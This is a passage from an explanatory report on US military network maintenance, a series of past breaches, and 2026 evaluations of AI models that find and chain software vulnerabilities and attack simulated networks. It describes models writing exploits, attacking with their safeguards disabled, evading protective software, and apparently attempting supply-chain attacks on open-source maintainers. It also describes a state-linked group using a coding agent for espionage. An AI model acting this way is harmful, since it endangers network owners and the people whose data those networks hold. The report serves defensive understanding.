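One finding closer to Stanton's complaint was that a program had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities an earlier test team had found in its system. Officials had identified fixes for the others and blamed the contractor for not making them. GAO also described a test team that deliberately made its activity easy to detect but went unnoticed for weeks. In another test the alarm worked, but operators ignored it because it was always red.

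GAO chose which programs to examine and did not name them, so its examples can't show how often each problem occurs. Testers may begin with access that an outsider would first have to gain, and some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic for that reason. But the tests lasted days or weeks, and a foreign intelligence service can spend years on a weapon it cares about.

### What the Pentagon's own testers found

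DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, assesses working networks as well as new equipment. Its red teams imitate an enemy and try to disrupt a command's work while the usual staff defend the network. This tests upkeep better than reading a program's security plan does, because the team attacks the network in its current state, including any missing patches.

In its annual report for fiscal 2014, DOT&E said it had found significant vulnerabilities in nearly every program it tested. They included outdated, unpatched and badly configured software, and DOT&E thought developers should have found most of the vulnerabilities earlier. These findings are some of the best public evidence that poor upkeep gives attackers a way in.

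By fiscal 2018, red teams were more often struggling to get into networks or stay in them. Robert Behler, then the director, called this encouraging but did not think the defenses were improving as fast as the attackers. Demand for red teams had more than doubled in three years, while private companies and the military's own cyber units were hiring away red team members.

JRSS did badly in DOT&E's tests even though it was newer than much of what it replaced. DOT&E keeps the details of its network tests classified, so outsiders can't tell what share of successful attacks began with a missing patch.

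In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its use of contractors. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Testing continues because the military services have their own test organizations, but DOT&E now oversees fewer programs.

The smaller office matters most when a service does not want bad news, as with the JRSS test that the Air Force postponed. With fewer outside testers, the services have more chances to avoid an unfavorable report. The smaller staff also makes recent years harder to compare with earlier ones, since a shorter list of published problems could mean only that fewer people were looking.

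### Real intrusions before 2025

The clearest example of a missed patch is the case investigators called Solar Sunrise. In February 1998, eight months after Eligible Receiver, two California teenagers and a young Israeli who advised them broke into military computers. They used a well-known flaw in Solaris, an operating system for servers, for which a patch had been available for months. The United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq at the time, and some officials at first suspected Baghdad.

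Ten years later a malicious program called agent.btz got into both the unclassified and the secret networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the breach began when someone plugged an infected memory stick into a military laptop in the Middle East. He called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to then and blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

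At the time, Windows could automatically start a program on a memory stick. Agent.btz used this feature to infect a computer, then copied itself onto the next stick someone plugged in. Staff carried files between networks on such sticks, so the program could reach the secret network even though that network had no internet connection. The program then tried to contact its makers for instructions, and NSA analysts noticed the signals in October 2008.

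The department banned memory sticks and began a cleanup called Operation Buckshot Yankee, which took about 14 months. Some officials who had worked on it told *Wired* in 2010 that they doubted a foreign government was responsible. They pointed out that the malware was fairly crude and could not easily send anything out of a network with no internet connection. There is no public evidence that the malware stole secrets.

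Turning off the automatic feature would have blocked the usual route of infection, even on an old computer. But the cleanup exposed poor maintenance. General Kevin Chilton, whose command was responsible for the networks, could not find out for over a month how many computers were on them or how those computers were configured. Without that information, a team can't tell when the cleanup is over.

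Neglect seems to have played a more direct part in a break-in on NMCI, the Navy's shared network, that US officials attributed to Iran in 2013. The intruders entered through a weakness in a public website, and the Navy needed about four months to remove them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that the Navy's contract with Hewlett-Packard, which then ran the network, did not require the company to secure a group of databases, and nobody else regularly did so. The upkeep was missing because the contract was badly written, and the Journal did not suggest that the Navy had moved the money to weapons.

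### A National Guard network

From March to December 2024, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, had access to the network of one state's Army National Guard. NBC News reported this in July 2025, citing a Department of Homeland Security memo. The hackers took administrators' passwords, network diagrams and soldiers' personal information. They also collected data traffic between that state's network and Guard networks in every other state.

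An intruder can use such material in later attacks. A network diagram shows which machines are worth reaching, and an administrator's password may let the intruder into them without exploiting a software flaw. The National Guard Bureau confirmed the break-in but said it had not prevented the Guard from carrying out its missions.

The public account does not explain how the hackers got in. In August 2025 the NSA and its partner agencies reported that Salt Typhoon and related groups had been very successful at exploiting publicly known flaws, including a 2018 flaw in Cisco network equipment. The agencies had not seen the groups use zero-days. If the hackers entered the Guard's network that way, a patch might have kept them out. But Cisco had found that Salt Typhoon mostly got into telephone companies with stolen passwords, which work even on a fully patched router.

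### The breach at the Defense Manpower Data Center

The Defense Manpower Data Center (DMDC) holds more than 60 million records about troops, veterans, civilian employees, contractors and their families. On 16 July 2026, its staff discovered a vulnerability in one of its file-sharing systems. According to notification letters quoted in *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (Markovic, 2026), a small number of "unauthorized users" had been opening files on the system since October 2025. The server held unencrypted personal information.

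A defense official told reporters that the breach affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). The files varied by person and included Social Security numbers, names, birth dates, contact details, race, sex and military job specialties.

The job details make this breach more dangerous than an ordinary theft of personal data. A criminal can use a Social Security number to open a credit account, but a foreign intelligence service could use the job codes to pick out the people who repair submarines or translate intercepted messages. Nobody has shown that a foreign service obtained the files.

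The department did not tell the public for more than two months. It had known about the breach for eight weeks when Stanton spoke at Billington on 10 September. DMDC began mailing letters in mid-September, and the first news report, Oliverio's *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (2026), appeared on 24 September.

The official said DMDC "immediately remediated the vulnerability" after finding it and that there was no evidence yet that anyone had misused the data. DMDC offered the people affected 12 months of free credit monitoring. The lack of known misuse is only mildly reassuring, because a thief can keep a Social Security number for years before using or selling it, and a spy might never use it in a way its owner could notice.

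TechSpot's *Pentagon data breach exposed data on more than 3 million people* (2026) pointed out that the department has not said which flaw the intruders used, how much they copied or why nobody noticed them for nine months. The department has not named a group or country either. News reports called the intruders hackers, but the phrase "unauthorized users" could also describe employees who opened files without permission.

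These gaps make it impossible to tell whether postponed upkeep was to blame. If the maker of the file-sharing software had released a patch before October 2025, DMDC failed to install it. If nobody knew about the flaw until July, prompt patching would not have helped. The flaw could also have been a mistake in the settings that control who can open a folder, which is as easy to make on a new server as on an old one. ABC News reported that DMDC had "patched" the system, but people often use that word for any repair.

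Encryption, which makes a file unreadable without a key, might have limited the damage. It protects data well if someone steals a disk or copies files from outside the system, but it helps less if the file-sharing system unlocks files for anyone it wrongly accepts as an authorized user.

DMDC could have ended the breach sooner without knowing about the flaw. Servers normally log who opens which files, and someone reading the log might have noticed strangers looking at large numbers of personnel records. Department policy requires a system's owners to check such logs at least once a week, according to *Class action alleges Department of War failed to protect data* (Richards, 2026). That would have meant roughly 40 checks between October and July.

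### What the Marines allege

On 20 October Tristyn Edwards, an active-duty Marine, and Morgan Stampfli, a former Marine, sued the department in federal court in Washington. They want to represent everyone whose information the intruders accessed. They allege that the department did not check its logs every week and did not encrypt Social Security numbers. The department's letters support the allegation about encryption, at least for the files on this server. The allegation about the logs is an inference from the nine months of access. It is plausible, but staff could also have checked the logs without recognizing the intrusion.

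Both men describe fraud that they link to the breach. Edwards reports $317.91 in false charges on a debit card, almost a month before he received a letter from DMDC. Stampfli reports that someone used his name, address, phone number and card details to place a $271.19 order that went to a stranger in Illinois. The breach alone does not easily explain the alleged fraud, because the department's list of exposed data does not include card numbers. A thief could have combined DMDC's data with a card number stolen elsewhere, but the two men would have to show that this happened.

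The complaint also cites a July 2026 report by the department's inspector general. According to Richards, the plaintiffs say it found the department's overall information security program ineffective for five years. In the summary of *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), the inspector general cautions that the results "do not fully represent" the department's overall rating. The report is dated 16 July, the same day DMDC found the flaw, so it came too late to warn officials. Earlier reports might have warned them, but a poor rating for the whole department would not show that anyone knew about this server.

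The plaintiffs are suing under the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires agencies to protect the records they hold. What officials knew matters because, to win damages, the plaintiffs must show that the department's failure was intentional or willful, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A 2019 appeals court ruling in a similar case may help them. Hackers had stolen millions of background-check files from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and the court let the victims sue partly because the agency had ignored repeated warnings from its inspector general. The government and its contractor later settled for $63 million.

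No court has yet decided whether any of the Marines' allegations are true. *Marines Sue DOD Over Data Breach Affecting 3M People* (Terrill, Law360) reported them as accusations, and there was no settlement when Richards wrote on 23 October.

### Whether intruders used AI

None of these accounts reports that an intruder used AI, though hackers have used it in other known attacks. The break-ins of 1998, 2008 and 2013 came before today's AI models. The reports on the National Guard describe a group that succeeded using known flaws and stolen passwords. The department has said so little about the method used in the DMDC case that AI use remains possible, but neither ABC News nor Markovic mentioned AI.

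The DMDC breach began almost a year before Stanton warned about AI, and the intruders may not have needed AI. A flaw that lets strangers open unencrypted files is serious by itself, so they would not have had to chain it with other flaws.

### Sorting the break-ins by cause

In a smaller case in February 2023, a contractor's email server was open to the internet without a password and exposed messages about US Special Operations Command. A year later, the department was still notifying the more than 20,600 people affected, according to GovExec (2024). In another smaller case, DISA had a data breach in 2019 but did not disclose which system was involved or what kind of breach it was, according to ITPro's *White House security agency rocked by data breach*.

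| Break-in | Known way in | Main cause | Would timely upkeep have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | A well-known flaw in Solaris | Missed patch | Yes |
| Agent.btz, 2008 | Infected memory stick | Unsafe setting; poor monitoring | Only if it included checking settings |
| Navy network, disclosed 2013 | Weakness in a public website | Nobody assigned to maintain security | Probably |
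| DISA, 2019 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Contractor's email server, 2023 | No password | Unsafe setting | Only if it included checking settings |
| National Guard, 2024 | Not disclosed | Perhaps a missed patch or stolen password; poor monitoring | Perhaps |
| DMDC, 2025–26 | Flaw in a file-sharing system | Age of flaw unknown; poor monitoring | Unknown |

Solar Sunrise is the only clear case of a missed patch, and it is almost as old as the period Stanton described. The Navy break-in best fits his broader complaint, since regular security work would probably have prevented it. Neither unsupported technology nor a zero-day is a confirmed cause of any case, though either could have caused the unexplained ones.

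The answer also depends on what counts as upkeep. If upkeep includes managing passwords, settings and logs as well as installing patches and new equipment, neglect contributed to most of the break-ins whose causes are known, but if it means only replacing old machines, these cases give little reason to blame neglect. Stanton spoke mainly about patches and operating-system upgrades, which fall between these two definitions.

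Seven break-ins are also a small and biased sample. The department usually has to notify people when it exposes their personal data, but it can keep the theft of a war plan secret. The sample therefore probably includes too many break-ins involving personnel files and email, and too few involving the switches and routers on bases. Intruders who used an unsupported router might also have gone undetected because they left so few traces.

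Measuring how much risk old equipment adds would require comparing how often intruders get into well-maintained and neglected networks of similar size and importance. Even a complete list of break-ins would not be enough. The department has the records to attempt the comparison, at least for systems whose age and patches it tracks, but it has not published one.

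## What experiments show AI can do with old software

An attacker can't use a flaw in a program until somebody finds it and works out how to turn it into a working attack. Both jobs could take weeks of an expert's time, so attackers had reason to reserve that effort for valuable targets and for flaws that were very useful on their own. In experiments during 2026, AI models did this work for tens to thousands of dollars, often with no human help. At that price, an attacker can afford to search code that everyone else has ignored and to combine flaws that are of little use alone. Flaws that already have a patch also become more dangerous on machines where nobody has installed it.

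### Why repairing by severity score fails

Security staff commonly rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more counts as critical, and 4 to 6.9 as medium. Suppose a base repairs only critical flaws and leaves these three alone:

| Machine | What the flaw allows | What an attacker needs first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | Seeing a clerk's login in the list of recent jobs | A connection to the base's network | 5.3 |
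| File server | Reading other people's private folders | An ordinary login | 6.5 |
| Network management computer | Taking full control of the machine | A technician's login | 6.7 |

An intruder gets onto the base's network, perhaps through an infected laptop, and finds the clerk's login on the printer. The same login works on the file server, where a technician has saved a password in a private folder. With that password the intruder takes over the management computer, which controls the base's switches, so the base loses its network even though it had no critical flaws.

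The scoring system lowers a flaw's score if an attacker needs a login to use it. This is sensible for a flaw considered by itself, because most outsiders don't have a login. But on this network an attacker can get one from the printer, so the flaw in the file server is more dangerous than its score suggests. The three flaws were scored correctly under the system, which rates each flaw without considering others on the same network.

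The number of possible combinations of flaws rises much faster than the backlog. A network with 900 minor flaws has about 121 million combinations of three, while one with 1,800 has about 970 million, or eight times as many. Nearly all of these combinations fail because the flaws don't fit together. But if one in ten million worked, an attacker would have about 12 routes through the smaller backlog and 97 through the larger. A human expert can look for such routes by checking what has become possible after each step. An AI model can do the same and try many more routes for the same money.

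The base could stop this intruder by repairing any one of the three flaws. The printer's flaw has the lowest score, but fixing it would stop the attack at the start. To see that, staff would need to know which machines the printer can reach and where the clerk's login works.

### How a model searches code

The most detailed public account of such a search comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described about a month of tests on a model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. They put a program and its source code, the text that programmers write, on a computer with no internet connection and asked the model to look for a vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files by how likely each was to contain one, placing code that handles data from the internet high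 and a list of fixed values low. Many copies of the model then worked at once, each on a different file.

Each copy of the model read the code, guessed where it might go wrong, and ran the program to test the guess. If the guess was wrong, it tried again. When it found a flaw, it wrote a report that included a demonstration, and another copy filtered out reports of trivial flaws. The demonstrations matter because AI models sometimes invent plausible flaws, and a crash that can be reproduced shows that the fault is real.

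One search covered OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that often runs firewalls and routers. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old vulnerability that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. It combined two mistakes. OpenBSD didn't check one of the numbers in incoming traffic, which was normally harmless. Other code would fail only if a number was both too low and too high, which seems impossible. Without that check, however, an extreme value could make the computer's arithmetic wrap around, like a car's odometer, and meet both conditions.

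The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganized the code. Testers had since fed FFmpeg millions of random video files without finding it. The model found this flaw and several others in several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000. Attackers would find it hard to use the flaw for anything worse than a crash. Still, the flaw weakens the argument that old software is safer because people have had longer to examine it, and its history shows that changing old code can create new flaws.

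Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model is powerful, and outsiders could check few of its findings at the time, because software makers had fully patched less than 1 percent of them. But the company hired outside specialists to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases.

### From a flaw to a working attack

Modern operating systems make many flaws hard to exploit. Linux, for example, puts its core code and data at random places in memory, so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know where to make the change. A second flaw that reveals the contents of memory lets the attacker find the right place. Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account. Stanton's claim that AI can chain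 small flaws together is therefore correct, at least on a single computer.

In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over certain file servers without a login. It also wrote a working attack within several hours, with no help after the first request. In several thousand scans of Linux, it found many flaws, but the system's layers of protection stopped it from exploiting any of them over a network.

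The experiment most relevant to a network with overdue patches tested Mythos Preview on flaws that were already public. The researchers gave it a list of 100 Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked usable and tried to write an attack for each, adding other flaws when needed. More than half of the attempts succeeded without human help. One of the more difficult attacks took less than a day and cost under $2,000. At that cost per attempt, each success would have cost less than $4,000 on average, including the failures.

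In a few cases the model referred to other people's published attack guides, so this experiment is weaker evidence that it can invent attacks. That hardly matters to a defender, because real attackers can read the same guides. A more important limitation is that the two attacks Carlini and colleagues explained in detail needed a permission that is turned off on most well-secured machines.

Writing one of these attacks used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, according to Carlini and colleagues. A base that waited a month to install a patch could therefore hope attackers would work on something else. That hope is much less reasonable if an attack takes a day to write and the attacker can work on 40 flaws at once.

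The attacker also needs less skill. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program and had a working attack the next morning. This supports Leiserson's remark to the Post that you don't need to be a math genius, though the engineers had a model the public could not use.

Newer models have scored higher. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser to measure how well models exploit flaws, separately from how well they find them. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent in a joint evaluation by the British and American governments, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100 percent, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

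The security company Irregular, in cooperation with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and devices with no planted flaws. The model achieved its goal in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a common browser. The browser test had a major protection switched off, so a real attacker would also have needed another flaw. The model solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

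### Crossing a network

An intruder who controls one machine still has to find others, get into them and keep track of a long plan. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI can do this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four connected sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

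In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a range that includes industrial control systems in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished that range. In both ranges the model started with network access and faced no defenders.

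AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, broke into it in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last attempt, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

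The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, with no human help. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The experiment also provides little evidence about the public version of the model, which has its safeguards on.

Safeguards on AI models protect the Pentagon only while developers control the best hacking models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. A full-length run on a range cost about $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another, though neither completed The Last Ones. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to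 Claude Mythos 5* reported that a Chinese open-weight model had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges, although neither could complete the hardest range. A lead of several months is useful for installing patches, but the Pentagon plans equipment replacement over years.

Twenty computers are also a tiny network by the Pentagon's standards. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line, on a much wider variety of simulated networks, 1,148 in all, covering 287 different chains of attack. The agents were better at getting in than at spreading afterward, and larger networks took them more work. So a model that can cross a small company's network may not be able to cross the whole DODIN. But a small network may be all an attacker needs, if it holds personnel files or controls a base's switches.

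### Networks with defenders

Most of these tests leave out the people and software that might notice an attack. An intruder on a real network has to avoid setting off alarms, but the models in AISI's early ranges did not.

| Test | Tester | Target | Models' success | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Linux flaws | Carlini and colleagues | Single machines | More than half of 40 attempts | None |
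| The Last Ones | AISI | About 20 weakly protected computers | 6 of 10 attempts | None |
| Zero Energy | AISI | A company network with stronger controls | 12 of 12 attempts | Nobody watching |
| Real software and devices | Irregular | Current products | 86 of 226 challenges | Protections varied by challenge |

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) included active defenders, though they were AI agents. One simulated company network had about 20 computers, with faults such as default and reused passwords. In 4 hours and 11 minutes, an AI attacker took full control of 11 of the 13 computers it found on the undefended network. The researchers then let other agents repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond to them. Across all the study's scenarios, including a military one, the defenders cut the attackers' success to between 0 and 55 percent.

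A smaller model that can run on an organization's own computers did as well as a leading model in several of those scenarios. Such a model could suit the military's classified networks, which can't send their data to an outside company. The result also suggests that AI attackers depend heavily on unrepaired faults, since fixing them was part of the defenders' job.

Other evidence suggests that defenses still make a difference. In Irregular's tests of evasion, or getting past security measures unnoticed, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time, almost the same rate as its predecessor, although it was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. But *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that some models could alter their attack code to get past the protective software on a computer, so relying on such software alone would be unwise.

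A cyber range with no defenders is a more realistic model of some military systems than of a bank. Setting off alerts does not hinder an AI attacker if nobody reads them. The intruders at the Defense Manpower Data Center went unnoticed for nine months, and one team testing a weapon system went unnoticed for weeks.

### Closed code and old military systems

Nearly all the flaws that Anthropic described in detail were in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The Pentagon's own programs are not public, so an attacker would first have to steal a copy, or experiment on the live system and risk being noticed. This makes it much harder to use AI against a system such as MOCAS, the old contract payment system, than against Linux.

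Much of the Pentagon's network consists of commercial products, such as Windows and Cisco routers, which a foreign intelligence service can also buy and test. The maker's source code is usually secret, but AI models can often find flaws without it. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rebuild approximate source code from finished programs, search it for flaws, and check the results against the original program. They reported vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in smartphone firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. None of these flaws had a patch yet, so the researchers gave no details.

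Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra reverse-engineered the software on an up-to-date phone and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. This was modern consumer software that many experts have studied. None of the tests covered a COBOL mainframe or equipment made only for the military, so nobody has shown publicly how well AI would do against such systems.

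Custom military software could be easier to attack than popular open-source programs once someone has a copy. Carlini and colleagues noted that people have examined the open-source programs so often that most of the simple flaws are gone, so the models had to find difficult ones. A program that only a few contractors have ever read may still have simple flaws.

The most vulnerable equipment is probably ordinary commercial products that their makers no longer support. When AI finds a decades-old flaw in a product's current version, the maker's patch reveals the flaw, but unsupported versions that share it will never get that patch. Carlini and colleagues advised owners of important legacy systems to decide now what they would do if someone reported a critical flaw in unsupported software.

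### The same tools in defenders' hands

Software makers can run the same searches and fix the flaws they find. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers first. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can remove flaws before releasing a program. They point to fuzzers, tools that feed programs random data. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of making software safer. The researchers also expect a difficult period first, in which attackers might have the advantage.

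AI can also help find unsafe settings, which contributed to several of the Pentagon's past break-ins. AISI spent two weeks using several models to check the settings of a test copy of its research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. AISI already knew the platform well and had staff ready to make the repairs.

For the Pentagon, the long-run advantage depends on maintenance. *90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) reports that the developers of Zeek, a program that monitors networks for intruders, searched their own code with OpenAI's models and published 74 security advisories within a few months. Attackers can now read those advisories, and organizations that use Zeek are safer only after they install the new version.

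## What is recorded of AI-driven attacks and newly found flaws

Public records show that people are publishing several times as many software flaws as in 2025, and that attackers are using somewhat more flaws than they did then. None of the available counts rose tenfold between 2025 and 2026. Hackers have also begun to use AI agents to attack governments and companies, but no report on those attacks names an old Pentagon system as a victim.

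### Did zero-days multiply by ten?

When Stanton said that zero-days had multiplied by ten, he could have meant the number of flaws published in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the number of zero-days that researchers find, or the number that attackers use. The number of flaws on the Pentagon's own networks is separate from all of these.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts published flaws monthly. Google counts the zero-days that attackers use. Its figures for 2025 appear in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), and newer ones appear in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, whether or not a patch existed at the time. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts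 the additions to that list.

| What is counted | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 3,983 a month on average | 17,223 in November | 4.3 times |
| Zero-days found by researchers | No full count | Over 10,000 serious flaws found with one AI model by 22 May | Unknown |
| Zero-days used in attacks | About 8 a month | 22 in August | Nearly 3 times |
| Flaws added to CISA's list | 224 by 27 November | 324 by 27 November | 1.4 times |
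| Flaws on Pentagon networks | Apparently no public figure | Apparently no public figure | Unknown |

The monthly number of published flaws took more than five years to rise tenfold. The total for November 2026 was about ten times the monthly average for 2021. The total for August, the last full month before Stanton's speech, was about ten times the monthly average for 2020 but only three times the average for 2025. Stanton's figure would therefore be right for all published flaws over about six years. Not all of them were zero-days, however, because makers find many flaws in their own products and usually have a patch ready when they publish them.

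He may instead have meant zero-days that researchers find. Anthropic said that its model Mythos Preview had helped identify more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about half the total published at those severities in 2025. A tenfold rise in such discoveries is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without a similar count for earlier years. Researchers also keep many discoveries private until the maker has a patch.

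### Why the published total grew

The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's version of the catalogue, shows the same trend. The writer Dror Poleg counted 9,919 new entries in July 2026, compared with 3,933 a year earlier. In February a forecasting group predicted about 59,000 published flaws for the year, with a 90 percent chance of a total between about 30,000 and 118,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI had counted 106,000 by the end of November, well above the prediction. Another month at the same average rate would bring the total to about 116,000, near the top of the range.

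The number of recorded flaws can rise because people search better or report differently, even if the software has not changed. Linux developers began assigning their own CVE numbers in February 2024 and gave them to thousands of routine bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025.

AI probably explains much of the growth in published flaws in 2026. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast people found and exploited flaws. Published flaws climbed steeply after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but the number of serious flaws at twenty large technology companies was already rising in February, according to Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*. Anthropic had used the model to find flaws before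 the announcement, which may account for some of the rise in March.

Even with the extra searching, about 8 percent of published flaws were critical in November 2026, the same share as in 2025, and the share rated high or critical rose from 41 to 46 percent. These ratings come mainly from whoever published the flaw, and they measure how much damage it could do, not how likely anyone is to attack it.

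Much of the growth looks less alarming by that second measure. The *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) examined flaws published by two large contributors to the catalogue. It counted a flaw as worth acting on if it was on CISA's list or a statistical model gave it more than a 10 percent chance of being attacked. Almost none of the growth was in flaws that met this test. The test considers each flaw separately, though, so it would miss many of the minor flaws that Stanton worries attackers could chain together.

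Even harmless flaws create work, because somebody has to decide that they are harmless. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US database, used to try to analyze every entry, adding details such as a severity score and the affected products. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reported that NIST gave up that goal on 15 April 2026 and now concentrates on the most dangerous flaws. Technicians on military bases therefore have less official help in sorting through a growing number of flaws.

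### The flaws that attackers use

Through July, CISA's list of known exploited flaws grew at about the same pace in 2026 as in 2025. From August to 27 November 2026, the agency added 152 flaws, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025. The monthly figures in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month* match KBY Technologies' count through October. The increase in additions to the list is much smaller than the increase in published flaws.

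The number of Cisco flaws added to the list rose from 7 to 22, the biggest change for any company. This matters for military bases because Cisco makes many of the routers and switches that connect large organizations. The additions also covered 123 makers, up from 92. As attackers target more products, a varied network like the Pentagon's is more likely to contain a listed flaw.

Of the flaws added to CISA's list in 2026, 42 had CVE numbers from 2023 or earlier, compared with 50 in the same part of 2025. That number should have risen if AI were mainly helping hackers revive forgotten flaws. But each flaw joins the list only once, so the count would not change if attackers returned to an old flaw that CISA had listed years ago, even though unpatched servers with that flaw could then be in more danger.

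Attackers used 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to Charrier and colleagues. There was no sign of a tenfold rise before 2026. Google counted 11 per month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August, Otto reported. The August figure covers only one month, and one attack can add several zero-days to the total. Some attacks in 2025 chained three or more together, and researchers had become better at recovering every flaw in a chain instead of just one.

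The count also leaves out attacks that nobody notices. Google recorded 14 zero-days in 2025 in "edge" devices, such as routers that connect a network to the outside world, but thought the true number was probably higher. Most of these devices cannot run the software that watches ordinary computers for intruders. State espionage groups favor them. Just over half of the zero-days Google linked to such groups were in edge devices and security equipment.

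### From disclosure to attack

Attackers seem to be taking less time to use newly published flaws, although the most recent measurement is indirect. AI OSINT (2026) compared the flaws that CISA added to its list between 1 January and 5 March 2025 with those added in the same period of 2026. The median time from publication to listing fell from 36.5 days to 13. CISA lists a flaw only after learning of an attack, so the attacks came earlier than these figures suggest. CISA may also have become quicker at updating its list. Both periods ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the later surge in AI discoveries can't explain the change.

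An older study by Google's Mandiant unit found that attackers exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 an average of five days after a patch came out, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019.

If an attack appears five days after a patch is released and a network takes 60 days to install the patch, the network is exposed for 55 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time from five days to one, the exposure rises only to 59 days. If attackers still take five days but the network installs the patch in 10, the exposure falls to five days. Attackers are already so fast that defenders can gain more by patching sooner than they would lose if attackers sped up further.

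The network's exposure also depends on the number of flaws. If attackers develop attacks on two of the network's flaws each month, and each flaw stays open for 55 days, an average of three to four are open to attack at any time. If they develop attacks on four a month, the average rises to about seven, even if the staff patch each one as quickly as before. The staff would probably slow down, because they would have twice as many patches to test.

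Attacks produced quickly do not always work. On 21 October 2026, developers released patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Otto reported that hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared online within days, but that most did not work and were probably written by AI. Defenders still have to spend time finding the few that do work.

### How hackers have used AI

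In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work, while people made a few important decisions, such as when to move from scouting to breaking in.

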